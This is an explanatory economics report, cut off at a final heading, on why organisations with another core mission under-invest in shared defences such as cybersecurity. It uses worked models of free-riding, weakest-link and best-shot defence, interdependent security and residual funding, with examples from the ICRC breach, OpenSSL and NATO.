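# Why organisations with another core mission under-invest in defence against shared threats

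## What counts as under-investment in a shared defence

Organisations often have to defend themselves against dangers that have little to do with their main purpose. A farm beside a river has to maintain a dike, and a relief charity has to protect its computers. When the danger also threatens others, an organisation's defence protects them too, so how much it should spend depends partly on the benefit to them. People often complain that such organisations spend too little, which can mean several things, each requiring different evidence.

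In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps people caught up in armed conflict, found that hackers had entered its servers. According to its news release *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022), the intruders reached confidential data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their families, people in detention, and people separated from their relatives by war, migration or disaster. The data came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, which run a tracing service called Restoring Family Links with the ICRC. The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement had been helping to reunite an average of twelve missing people with their families each day. After the attack, the ICRC had to shut down the systems behind the tracing service.

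Dissent (2022), in *Cyber-attack on ICRC*, a post on DataBreaches.net, quoted the ICRC's later account of the break-in. The hackers got in through an unpatched critical flaw in software that checks users' identity. These facts alone don't show that the ICRC spent too little on security. A capable attacker can beat a well-funded defence, and a slow routine can leave a flaw open as easily as a lack of money can. To show that the ICRC spent too little, one would have to know how much safer further spending would have made the files, and how much tracing work the ICRC would have given up to pay for it.

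### Mission, threat, good and priority

An organisation's core mission is the purpose it exists for and the one its leaders, staff and funders judge it by. The ICRC's mission is to help the victims of conflict, and presumably few donors give to it to fund server maintenance. The mission may still depend on the defence. When the ICRC's servers went down, its tracing work stopped, or at least slowed to what staff could do by other means.

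A shared threat is a danger that would harm several organisations or the public, so that one party's defence also protects others. An attack on the ICRC's servers fits this definition, because they held information collected by Red Cross and Red Crescent societies around the world as well as by the ICRC's own team (*Cyber security incident*, 2022). A national society could guard its own computers carefully and still lose its files through a weakness in the ICRC's servers. The second half of the definition excludes dangers that several organisations face but where one's defence doesn't protect the others. Two charities on one street may both fear burglars, but a better lock on one door does nothing for the other charity and may even send the burglar there. In that case, the two charities together could be spending too much on locks.

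The ICRC's security staff produce a collective good for the national societies, meaning something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it. Economists usually set a stricter test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the textbook definition of a public good, which requires two properties: one person's use of it takes nothing away from another's, and nobody can shut others out of it. A collective good needs only the second property. A street light has that property because the householder who pays for it cannot stop a neighbour from seeing by it.

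Such a good is always collective for a particular group. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, fire protection in Lower Manhattan does nothing for the Bronx. A charity that keeps its files elsewhere gains nothing from the security of the ICRC's servers. The ICRC could in principle have refused to hold a society's files, but while it held them, it could hardly have protected some societies' files and not others'.

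The last of these terms, priority ordering, is the order in which an organisation satisfies its goals when money, staff or attention run short. Surveys measure it only roughly. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that cyber security was a high priority for senior managers in 72% of businesses and 60% of charities. But a manager can call any number of things a high priority at once. The ordering becomes visible when an organisation has to give something up. A representative of a small health and social care business, for example, told the survey's interviewers that, with the economy as it was, the company could not simply find "18 grand" for new computer systems.

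The charities' figure was 68% a year earlier. The fall came mainly from charities with incomes under £100,000, whose figure dropped from 64% to 53%, while the figure for those with £500,000 or more hardly changed (88%, then 87%). The poorest organisations may have cut security first when money was tight, or small charities may have decided they had little worth stealing. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

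### Three meanings of "too little"

Under-investment here means spending less on defence than would be best for all who bear the threat, counted together. Someone who says that an organisation spends too little on defence may instead mean that defence takes a small share of its budget, or that spending more would serve the organisation's own interest. This section does not use the term in either of those senses.

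An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a charity with a yearly budget of £10 million keeps files for several partners. A breach would cost the charity £2 million in repairs and lost donations, and cost the partners and the people in the files another £6 million. Spending on security makes a breach less likely, but each further £100,000 reduces the risk by less than the one before. The expected loss is the loss from a breach multiplied by its probability.

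| Yearly spending on security | Chance of a breach in a year | Expected loss to the charity | Expected loss to everyone, charity included |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 20% | £400,000 | £1,600,000 |
| £100,000 | 12% | £240,000 | £960,000 |
| £200,000 | 8% | £160,000 | £640,000 |
| £300,000 | 6% | £120,000 | £480,000 |
| £400,000 | 5% | £100,000 | £400,000 |

If the charity chooses its defence spending in steps of £100,000, the first step lowers its own expected loss by £160,000. The second would lower it by only £80,000, which is less than the step costs, so a charity that considers only its own interest stops at £100,000. For everyone together, the second step saves £320,000, the third saves £160,000 and the fourth saves £80,000. The fourth is the first step that saves the group less than it costs, so the best amount for the group is £300,000.

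At £100,000, then, the charity under-invests by £200,000 a year, even though it has weighed its own costs and benefits correctly. If it spent nothing, it would be failing itself as well as its partners, and a competent finance director could justify the first £100,000 by the charity's own interests alone. If it spent the full £300,000, it would be investing the right amount, but that is only 3% of its budget and might look negligent in a newspaper.

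The same reasoning holds without the numbers. If z is spending on defence, p(z) is the chance of the loss at that level of spending, and L is the size of the loss, then the best z minimises the total cost, z + p(z) × L. If each extra pound reduces the risk by less than the last, the total is lowest when one more pound of spending lowers the expected loss by exactly one pound. L is the organisation's own loss when working out what is best for it, and everyone's combined loss when working out what is best for the group. As long as the defence helps the others rather than pushing the danger onto them, the group's best amount is never lower than the organisation's own. The two are equal when nobody else stands to lose anything, or when more spending would no longer reduce the risk.

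Counting losses together requires a common measure, and money is a poor measure of the harm to a detainee whose details may have reached the wrong people. If a relief charity spends £100,000 on security, the calculation must also include the relief work that the money would have paid for. If that work does a great deal of good, each pound spent on defence has to achieve more to be worthwhile, and the amount of defence spending that is best for everyone is lower.

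### Why a budget share proves nothing

Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, interviewed senior executives at American firms and found that security took between 3% and 12% of the firms' information technology budgets. These percentages don't show whether the firm at 3% was careless or the one at 12% prudent, partly because they depend on the size of the budget. A firm that buys a lot of new hardware will show a lower share for the same defence, and the share would be lower still as a percentage of the firm's total spending. Likewise, if the charity in the example had a budget of £100 million and faced the same danger, the best amount for it to spend would still be £300,000, which would now be 0.3% of its budget.

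The right amount to spend depends on the size of the loss, the chance of it, and how much each extra pound would reduce that chance. A share measures none of these, so choosing a better base would not make the inference valid. Suppose breaches were ten times rarer than in the table. The first £100,000 would then cut the chance from 2% to 1.2% and save the whole group £64,000, which is less than it costs, so nobody should spend it. Or suppose breaches were as likely as before but harder to prevent, so that the first £100,000 cut the chance only from 20% to 19%. That would save £80,000, and unless later steps did better, the right amount would again be nothing, even though the threat would be as serious as before.

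Low spending can therefore have a good reason. In the British survey, among organisations that had noticed a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was £0. For charities, the middle half of the answers ranged from £0 to £80, and the 95th percentile was only £1,000. A trustee of a small charity who read those figures could reasonably rank security below other priorities.

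The trustee should not rely too heavily on these figures. DSIT warns that the survey misses attacks which organisations failed to detect or would not report, and that very costly incidents are too rare and too varied for a survey of this size to measure well. With this kind of threat, much of the expected loss may come from those costly incidents. Organisations also estimate the costs themselves, and they have little reason to include what a breach cost the people whose data they hold. Those people's losses matter here because 22% of charities, compared with 14% of businesses, said they held personal data without protection such as encryption or anonymisation. The figures are therefore some evidence of whether low spending suits the charities, but much weaker evidence of whether it suits everyone.

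The American interviews come closer to answering the second question. Executives mostly described the risk as an expected loss, and the benefit of security as the money saved when breaches did not happen or did less damage. Gordon and colleagues report that the executives gave little, if any, thought to effects on others, which means they used the third column of the table and ignored the fourth. The interviews are good evidence of how the executives reasoned, but weaker evidence that they under-invested, because the two columns differ only to the extent that a breach hurts outsiders, which the interviews did not measure. In the survey that followed, all firms had trouble estimating what future breaches would cost them, and a firm that cannot estimate its loss may spend too much or too little even by the standard of its own interests.

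Occasionally, the sums are so small relative to the task that under-investment is easier to identify. OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw in it, known as Heartbleed. Until then, the foundation behind OpenSSL had received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers. The magazine estimated that this would buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. In ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*, the foundation's president, Steve Marquess, asks for enough money to employ half a dozen people full time instead of the one it had.

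The foundation earned income from consultancy as well as donations, and Marquess was appealing for funds. Nobody can know whether a second programmer would have caught the flaw. Even so, the case that OpenSSL's users under-invested looks strong to me on the kind of calculation above, because a single mistake exposed a great many of them at once, and a second person would probably have made a real difference where one was looking after so much code. This conclusion doesn't depend on what share of any user's budget went to OpenSSL.

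### Three explanations

Defence often ranks low among an organisation's priorities. One explanation is that each organisation pays less for a shared defence because other organisations' payments protect it too, which economists call free-riding. Another is residual funding, in which leaders pay first for the core work on which others judge them, and defence receives only what is left. The low ranking may also be right, because the danger is slight or the available defences are poor, and the money does more good in the core mission.

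These explanations lead to different expectations. A charity that free-rides would still buy whatever protection is worth the money to it alone (£100,000 in the example), unless it could count on its partners to provide even that. Under residual funding, it would spend only what its mission left over, so its spending would rise and fall with its budget whether or not the danger had changed, and could end up below what its own safety requires. If the charity is right to rank defence low, its spending should rise when the danger grows or better defences become available, and there is no under-investment to explain. The test cases are Jewish communal organisations facing Nazism, flood and fire defence, the safety bodies that some industries fund jointly, and the companies that build artificial intelligence. They are comparable only in how people allotted money and attention, not in the dangers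 themselves.

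## The view that each organisation leaves the cost to others

When several organisations benefit from the same defence, each has a reason to let the others pay for it. Like the charity in the earlier example, each can judge its own interest correctly, and the group can still end up with far too little defence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, a member of a group may have an incentive not to contribute if its benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, its own contribution would probably cost it more than it gets back, and its decision will hardly affect what the others do. A national Red Cross society deciding whether to help pay for the ICRC's server security could be in this position. Its files are safe without its money if the other societies pay, and its own small payment won't make the servers safe if they don't.

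### What the group should spend and what its members will spend

Samuelson gave the theory its mathematical form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), though he traced it to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. A loaf of bread feeds only whoever eats it, so a buyer need only consider whether it is worth the price to him. But a unit of shared defence protects everyone, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. The group should therefore keep buying defence until the sum of the members' marginal benefits (what each would gain from one more unit) equals the marginal cost of that unit. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided that the taxes that pay for the good do not distort people's other choices.

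A member that decides separately pays the whole cost of any unit it adds but receives only part of the benefit, so it stops adding units when its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. Mancur Olson described this rule in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and he and Richard Zeckhauser applied it to countries in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They argue that when a group is very large and each member's part of the benefit is very small, usually nobody has a reason to buy any of the shared good voluntarily, which is why states levy taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. In a small group, some members may make considerable sacrifices, but the total still tends to fall short.

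Suppose five organisations face the same threat and together spend G thousand pounds on defence. Each gains 100 × ln(G) thousand pounds. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so early spending buys more protection than later spending. An extra pound of spending is worth 100/G pounds to each organisation.

One more unit of defence costs 1 and is worth 100/G to each member, where G is the group's total spending. A member deciding alone therefore pays for more until G reaches 100. The other four stop at the same point, so the five spend 100 in total, or 20 each if they divide it equally. The rule doesn't determine the division, and one member might pay the whole amount. For the group as a whole, one more unit is worth 500/G, which equals its cost at G = 500.

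If each member paid 100 towards that larger total, each would gain about 161 from the better defence, pay 80 more than before, and end about 81 better off. But an agreement to do this would not hold by itself. A member that withdrew its 100 would cut the total to 400, lose about 22 in protection and save 100. The other four would also lose about 22 each, but the member that withdrew would not bear those losses. Recruiting more members would not help either. With ten members, the joint best would be 1,000, but they would still spend only 100 between them.

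Suppose instead that one of the original five gains 200 × ln(G), perhaps because it is twice as large and has twice as much to lose. It keeps spending until G = 200. At that level, one more unit is worth only half its cost to each of the other four, so they spend nothing. The best level for the five together rises to 600, because their marginal benefits now add up to 600/G.

The large member gets a third of the benefit and pays the whole cost. Each small member is better off than it would have been as one of five equal members who had agreed on the ideal 500. If all five moved to 600 and paid in proportion to their benefits, each small member would gain only about 10 and the large one about 220. The large member therefore has to persuade the others, and its bargaining position is weak because, as Olson and Zeckhauser point out, a threat to stop paying is hard to believe from the member that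 would lose most by carrying it out.

### Who paid for NATO

In the 1960s many Americans thought their country paid too much of NATO's cost. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that one could explain this imbalance without supposing that Americans were more public-spirited than their allies. Other things being equal, a country with a larger economy has more to protect. Looking back on the work, Zeckhauser (2015) writes that a player twice as big benefits twice as much. On this account, larger allies would spend more on defence both in total and as a percentage of their income.

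In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across fourteen NATO members (all but Iceland), the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the percentage spent on defence was 0.49. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. With fourteen countries, chance alone would produce one this high less than one time in twenty. The correlation for 1960 was 0.64. The pattern was about as strong after the two economists allowed for income per head, so it is not explained by the bigger allies also being richer per head.

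Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy of the fourteen but spending of 7.7%, more than any ally except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army served Portugal's own purposes as well as the alliance's. Economists call such combined benefits joint products.

NATO's pipelines, supply depots and other shared facilities allowed a stricter test because the allies paid for them differently, with each agreeing to bear a fixed percentage of the cost of whatever the alliance built. In the worked example, suppose the large member must pay a third of the cost of every unit and each small member a sixth. A small member then wants more defence until 100/G falls to 1/6, which happens at G = 600. The large member wants more until 200/G falls to 1/3, which also happens at G = 600. All five members now favour the amount that is best for the group,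 out of self-interest alone.

The table gives each country's share of the total for the same fourteen allies in 1960, calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's published figures.

| Country | National income | Military budgets | Shared facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Britain | 8.8% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
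| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Portugal | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Smaller economies tended to pay a larger percentage of their income for the shared facilities, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Cost-sharing alone would have removed the large allies' disproportionate burden, but not reversed it. Other factors plausibly explain the reversal. The facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually belonged to their host countries, and a small country could gain some prestige by paying generously towards an inexpensive item. Even so, the contrast between the two kinds of spending is hard to explain by a difference in public spirit, since the same governments paid for both.

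Elsewhere the results were more mixed. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies tended to come closer to paying their full assessments, or to exceed them (a correlation of 0.40). Larger donor countries also tended to give a higher percentage of their income in foreign aid. That correlation was strong in the figures for 1960 (0.77), but too weak to rule out chance in those for 1962 (0.44).

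The correlations concern who paid, and do not test the model's further implication that NATO as a whole spent too little. Olson and Zeckhauser claimed only that the members of an international body would get less of the collective good than they themselves would want, not that every such body ought to spend more. The American budget is also a doubtful measure of what the United States paid for European security, because much of it went on commitments in other parts of the world, as European governments often pointed out. Those commitments would have raised the American percentage whether or not anyone in Europe was free-riding.

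Later tests partly support this caution. Economists who compared the allies' defence burdens with their national incomes found little sign of the pattern after 1967, although it reappeared after 2002. A common explanation for its disappearance is that NATO changed its strategy in 1967 to rely less on the threat of all-out nuclear retaliation, most of which the United States supplied for everyone, and more on conventional troops, who mainly defend the country that fields them. If that is right, the size of the free-riding problem depends on how much of a defence's benefit goes to others, and it can change within a few years even when the members and their mission stay the same.

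### Defences that do not simply add up

In the worked example, a pound protects the group equally well whoever spends it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this standard case summation and described two other ways that separate efforts can combine. In the weakest-link case, the group's protection depends only on the smallest effort any member makes, just as a dike protects the land behind it only as well as its lowest stretch. In the best-shot case, it depends only on the largest effort, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough for everybody.

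Suppose instead that G is the smallest amount that any of the five equal organisations spends. A member then gains nothing by spending more than the others, and spending less lowers everyone's protection, including its own. It will match the others up to 100, where one more unit of defence is worth exactly 1 to it. Raising G by one unit now costs the group 5, because every member has to spend one more, and is worth 500/G to the group. The best level for the group is therefore also 100, and the members can reach it without agreeing on who should pay for whom.

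They may still fail to reach it. If the other four stop at 30, a member has no reason to go beyond 30. When the members differ, the least willing one sets the limit. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction puts the outcome for two unequal parties at the most that the less willing one would ever give. The large member in the example would go to 200, but its partners stop at 100, so anything it spent beyond that would be wasted. The joint best in this case is 120, so the shortfall is small.

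The outcome is much worse under best-shot defence, where G is the largest amount that any one member spends. Suppose a small member is already spending 100. Under summation, the large member could bring the total to 200 by adding another 100. Under best-shot defence, it would have to spend the full 200 itself to raise G to 200, for a gain of only about 139, so it spends nothing.

| How efforts combine | Five equal members: level reached | Joint best | One larger member: level reached | Joint best |
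|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 100 | 500 | 200 | 600 |
| Weakest link | up to 100 | 100 | up to 100 | 120 |
| Best shot | 100 | 500 | 100 or 200 | 600 |

These results agree with Hirshleifer's general finding that voluntary payment falls short by less in weakest-link cases and by more in best-shot ones. He thought the weakest-link case might also explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

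The OpenSSL flaw looks like a best-shot problem. One competent repair by anyone would have protected every website that used the software, and each user could reasonably suppose that somebody better placed was looking after it. A group of charities with access to one another's computer systems is closer to a weakest-link problem. The simple account of free-riding, in which everyone waits for a rich member to pay, would fit this case poorly, because the rich member's spending cannot make up for a neglected password at another charity.

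### When one organisation's care depends on another's

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The suitcase containing the bomb came from Malta through Frankfurt to London, where it was loaded onto the flight, and nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or London. Even perfect screening of the bags that Pan Am itself checked in for the flight would not have stopped the bomb. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses the transfer of luggage between airlines as a model for a wider class of problems, in which what a firm gains from protecting itself depends on whether others do the same.

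The first example has two identical firms. Each faces a 0.2 chance of a loss that starts on its own premises, and a 0.1 chance of one that spreads from the other firm if the other has not protected itself. The loss is 1,000. Protection costs c and removes the firm's own risk, but not the risk from the other firm. A firm can lose no more than 1,000 even if both disasters occur, because a plane, for example, can be destroyed only once. The table shows what one firm should expect to pay for protection and losses combined.

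| | Other firm invests | Other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm invests | c | c + 100 |
| This firm does not | 200 | 280 |

The 280 is 200 for the firm's own risk plus 80 for the risk from the other firm. The outside risk adds 80 rather than 100 because it matters only in the 80% of cases where the firm has not already caused its own loss.

If the other firm invests, this one should invest whenever c is below 200. If the other firm does not, investing pays only when c + 100 is less than 280, so c must be below 180. If p is the firm's own risk, q the risk from the other firm and L the loss, the two limits are pL and pL(1 − q). Protection is worth less when the other firm has not invested because there is a 10% chance that the other firm would cause the loss anyway.

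At a cost of 185, two outcomes are stable. If both firms invest, each pays 185 and neither wants to stop. If neither invests, each expects to lose 280, but neither wants to be the only one to start. Both would prefer the outcome in which both invest, and the only obstacle is that neither is confident the other will. A credible announcement by one firm that it will invest might be enough to persuade the other.

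When protection costs between 200 and 280, neither firm will invest, whatever the other promises. Yet both would be better off if both invested, since each expects to lose 280 if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off. The firms will invest only if somebody forces them to or gives them an incentive. If protection costs more than 280, they are right to do without it. On these figures, the range of costs in which mutual assurance would solve the problem is only a quarter as wide as the range in which force or incentives are needed.

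The size of the group and how far a threat can spread within it also matter. Kunreuther and Heal find that with ten airlines the lower limit hardly changes (180.9), because a dangerous bag can reach only one other airline's plane. The limit is much lower for a computer virus, which can reach every machine on a network. Under their formula for networks, with the same figures, an organisation surrounded by nine unprotected ones would pay no more than about 77 for protection, and the limit falls towards zero as the network grows.

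A network of this kind can also tip, meaning that once enough members buy protection, the rest follow. If protection costs 150, an organisation on the ten-member network will buy it only if no more than two of the others are unprotected. An outsider who wanted to make the network safe might therefore need to persuade only some of the members.

In this model a firm becomes more willing to spend when others spend, whereas under summation it becomes less willing. Low spending in a group of organisations could therefore mean that each is relying on the others to spend, or that each holds back because it expects the others not to. An observer can tell which is true only by seeing how the others respond when one member starts to spend more.

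Researchers have measured the benefit to others directly in the case of car theft. LoJack is a hidden device that helps the police recover a stolen car. Unlike a visible lock, it also protects other owners, because thieves cannot tell which cars have it. In an earlier draft of their article, Kunreuther and Heal cite Ayres and Levitt (1998), who found that in high-crime areas one more LoJack brought society benefits worth as much as 15 times its cost, while buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. This is better evidence of under-investment than NATO's budgets, because it compares benefits with costs, whereas the budgets only show how much each member pays relative to the others.

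### When one party's spending replaces another's

Suppose that a foundation gives 40 towards the defence of the five equal organisations in the summation example. They were going to spend only 100 in total, so they cut their own payments to 60, and the total does not change. If the foundation gives 150, the organisations stop paying, and total spending rises by only 50. Economists use the term "crowding out" for a fall in one party's spending because another has spent more.

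Taxing the members leads to the same result. If a government took 8 from each of the five and spent the 40 on defence, each would reduce its voluntary payment by 8. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved more generally that moving a small amount of wealth between people who already contribute to a public good leaves the total contribution unchanged. Larger transfers change who contributes, and so change the total.

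The worked example overstates how much outside gifts displace members' own spending on defence. Its members put none of the money they save back into defence, while a real organisation that found itself better off would probably buy a little more of most things, including security. Barbieri and Malueg also showed that when members do not know how much the others value the good, an extra pound from outside can displace less than, exactly or more than a pound of members' own spending.

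Crowding out can also fail to occur when the danger is extreme. Between 1941 and 1944, as the United States mobilised, Britain received increasing protection from its ally, yet the British war effort held steady or grew. Olson and Zeckhauser explain this by supposing that a country in mortal danger wants all the defence it can get, so it puts whatever it saves through an ally's help back into defence. In that case no ally reduces its own effort because another is doing more, though together they may still spend less than would be best for them.

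Where each member's protection depends on the others', outside money may even lead members to spend more of their own. A grant that secures two or three members of the computer network could make it worthwhile for the others to secure themselves. A funder therefore needs to know how the members' efforts combine to judge whether a subsidy will add to their spending or replace it.

### Why people give more than they should on this theory

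People free-ride much less in laboratory experiments than the theory implies. In a typical experiment, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 of a token to every player, so a player who puts one in loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6. A selfish player would give nothing, although the group would do best if everyone gave everything. Players usually begin by giving between 40% and 60% of their tokens.

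Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, accept that there is far less free-riding than traditional theory predicts. They suggest that one reason is that many collective goods do not follow the summation rule, under which contributions add up. In their experiments, players chose one after another under each of Hirshleifer's three rules. As the theory implies, people free-rode least when the smallest contribution counted and most when only the largest did. People evidently respond to the incentives that the theory describes, but this does not explain why players are so generous in the standard game, which uses the summation rule.

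Defenders of the theory reply that the generosity doesn't last. When the same group plays repeated rounds, contributions fall, in many experiments to a fifth of the tokens or less by about the tenth round. Defenders think this happens because players learn that keeping their tokens is in their interest. But it may equally happen because many people are willing to give as long as others do, and cut back when they feel let down. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When experimenters unexpectedly restart the game with the same players, contributions jump up again, although the players are unlikely to have forgotten what they learned.

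Generosity on this scale would reduce under-investment without ending it. If each of the five organisations in the worked example valued a pound of benefit to any of the others at 25p, one more unit would be worth 200/G to each of them, and they would spend 200 in all. That is twice what selfish members would spend, but still well short of 500.

It is also uncertain how well the students' behaviour predicts that of organisations. The students were giving away their own winnings, whereas a charity's finance director would be giving away money that donors meant for something else, and might think that wrong however much she sympathised with other charities. On the other hand, organisations deal with one another for years and care about their reputations, so they should find it easier than strangers in a laboratory to sustain an agreement. Even so, the American executives described in the previous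 section largely ignored outsiders' losses, which makes them more like the selfish members of the model than like the students.

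## The view that the core mission decides what gets funded

Free-riding is possible only when somebody else might pay. Suppose a charity has nobody else to rely on, because it keeps only its own files and a breach would hurt no one outside it. If security costing £100,000 a year would lower its expected loss by £160,000, a charity that compared the two sums would buy it. Many scholars of organisations would not assume that the charity would make this comparison, because they think leaders fund the core mission first and turn to other things afterwards, seldom weighing defence against the mission.

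### One goal at a time

Richard Cyert and James March laid the groundwork for this view in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things and never fully agree, whereas economists had usually treated it as one decision-maker with one aim, profit. For each goal, managers have an aspiration level, a result they would accept as good enough, based largely on past results and those of similar firms. They work on a goal when results fall below that level and move on to another once they reach it, which Cyert and March called sequential attention to goals. In a factory, for example, the sales staff want quick deliveries and the production staff want long, steady runs of one product. Managers can satisfy the customers for a while and then smooth out production, without deciding how much steadiness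 a day's delay is worth.

Letting the core mission decide what gets funded saves a lot of thought and argument. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict within organisations, quotes the management scholar Henrich Greve, who thinks it makes decisions easier but possibly worse. But it may be sensible. In the computer simulations in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, simple organisations given many loosely related goals at once tended to get stuck, because almost any change that helped with one goal hurt another. Organisations that worked on a few goals at a time could still improve, so a neglected goal is not in itself a sign of bad management.

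If managers turn next to whichever goal is in trouble, defence gets attention after an attack and loses it as the memory fades. Safety News Alert describes a similar pattern in a study by Francisco Polidoro of the University of Texas. After a serious error, organisations learned about safety for a time. Their attention then drifted to other goals, and errors became more likely again.

If the goals instead have a fixed order, defence has to wait until managers have satisfied every goal above it, which may never happen. The research in *Content and process* gives this version some support. Poor results on a lower-priority goal led managers to act only when results on a higher-priority goal were good. In another study, firms that pursued more goals at once were less likely to improve on most of them, including market share, costs and exports, but their revenue and profit margins did not suffer.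 The review suggests that revenue and margins are less tied to other goals, but the result would be the same if managers simply looked after revenue and margins first.

### What is left over

Under residual funding, an organisation funds its goals in a fixed order. Suppose it has an income of 100 and its leaders aim to spend 90 on the mission, which leaves 10 for defence. If income falls by 8% to 92 and the target stays at 90, defence gets 2. This is an 80% cut, although the danger and the good that defence could do have not changed.

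If Y is income and M is the mission target, defence gets Y − M, or nothing when income is below the target. A small percentage change in income changes defence spending by Y/(Y − M) times that percentage, which is ten times for an income of 100 and a target of 90. The smaller the remainder, the larger its percentage changes. With a target of 98, a 2% fall in income would leave nothing for defence.

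| Income | Defence under residual funding (target 90) | Defence at a fixed 10% of income |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 92 | 2 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 108 | 18 | 10.8 |

A fixed 10% is not necessarily the right amount, but it is a useful comparison because leaders who weighed defence against the mission would normally cut both when money ran short. The first pounds spent on defence do the most good, so once defence had been cut far enough, leaders would do better to cut mission spending instead.

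The growth shown in the last row may not solve the problem, because the theory of aspiration levels holds that leaders who have had a good year tend to expect more of the next one. Suppose that after income reaches 108 they raise the mission target to 98, which brings defence back down to 10. If income then returns to 100 before they lower the target, defence gets 2, compared with 10 when income was last at that level.

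The charity's budget shows how this leads to a shortfall by the charity's own standard. Its income is £10 million. If the trustees want to spend £9.9 million on relief, security gets the remaining £100,000, which is exactly what it needs. A 1% fall in donations would then eliminate the security budget. The trustees would have protected £100,000 of relief work but added £160,000 to the charity's expected loss.

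Salaries and leases are hard to cut within a year, so leaders who value defence as highly as the mission may still cut defence first because it is the only spending they can postpone. A single bad year is therefore weak evidence of residual funding, and a shortfall lasting several years is better evidence. Residual funding can also give defence too much. A rich organisation with a modest mission target might spend 18 on defence when 10 would do. Cyert and March used the word "slack" for resources beyond what an organisation needs, and thought that it reduced conflict between people with different goals by letting each have something.

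### What the dominant group thinks the organisation is for

So far this report has treated the mission as a number in a budget, but somebody has to choose that number. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, a study of how officials shape American foreign policy, Halperin used the term "organisational essence" for the dominant group's view of what the organisation's missions and capabilities should be. In the American air force after the Second World War, that group was largely officers who flew bombers, and they saw the essence of the service as flying combat aircraft against distant targets. The air force also had to carry the army's troops, but people did not join it for that work.

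Halperin thought officials would be indifferent to tasks outside the essence, unless losing one might help a rival take over something they did care about. In that case, they would fight to keep it. This is awkward for defence because a department may neglect a task and still refuse to let anyone else have it.

During the war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the army's ground forces similarly suspected that central control of aircraft was a ploy to let the airmen concentrate on strategic attack and on cutting enemy supply lines, and pay less attention to the troops. The airmen feared that ground commanders would use up the aircraft on local support. Both sides expected whoever controlled the aircraft to put their own mission first, but this doesn't show that either side was right.

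The political scientist James Q. Wilson made a related argument in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He wrote that an agency has a sense of mission when its managers and front-line staff widely share and endorse one view of its central tasks. This is a great advantage because people who believe in their work need less supervision. But they also put less energy and money into tasks outside that view, and resist new tasks that seem incompatible with it. Ambitious staff then have a reason to avoid those tasks, so the people who do them may be less able or have less influence.

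If Halperin and Wilson are right, money alone may not be enough. Under residual funding, a grant that more than covers the mission target would raise spending on defence. But if an agency's best people avoid security work, the grant might pay for a security department that the rest of the agency ignores.

### What reaches the agenda

Leaders may also neglect defence without ever having ranked it low. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, starts from the limits of attention, by which he means both noticing an issue and giving it time and effort. He proposes three principles. Decision-makers' actions depend on the few issues and possible answers they are attending to. Their attention depends on the situation they are in. The firm's rules, resources and social relationships determine which situations they meet and which issues come up there.

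For the second principle he cites field experiments on littering, in which the setting varied but the people were much the same. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and even less where a single piece of litter lay on the ground, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering.

Ocasio gives the example of a committee meeting, where the location, length, papers and agenda all affect what members think about. If they meet in a factory, manufacturing problems are more likely to come to mind. Similarly, a charity's trustees could care sincerely about security but discuss it for only five minutes a year, because the agenda follows the charity's aid programmes and the head of security reports to them only through other managers. In that case, moving security to the top of the agenda should raise spending on it even if the danger and the charity's income stay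 the same.

Ocasio calls his model a set of constructs and mechanisms rather than a full theory of how firms behave. It helps show where neglect might come from. But it has so many parts (rules, players, positions, resources and more) that someone could probably find one to explain any firm's spending after the fact.

### Paying for results that someone can count

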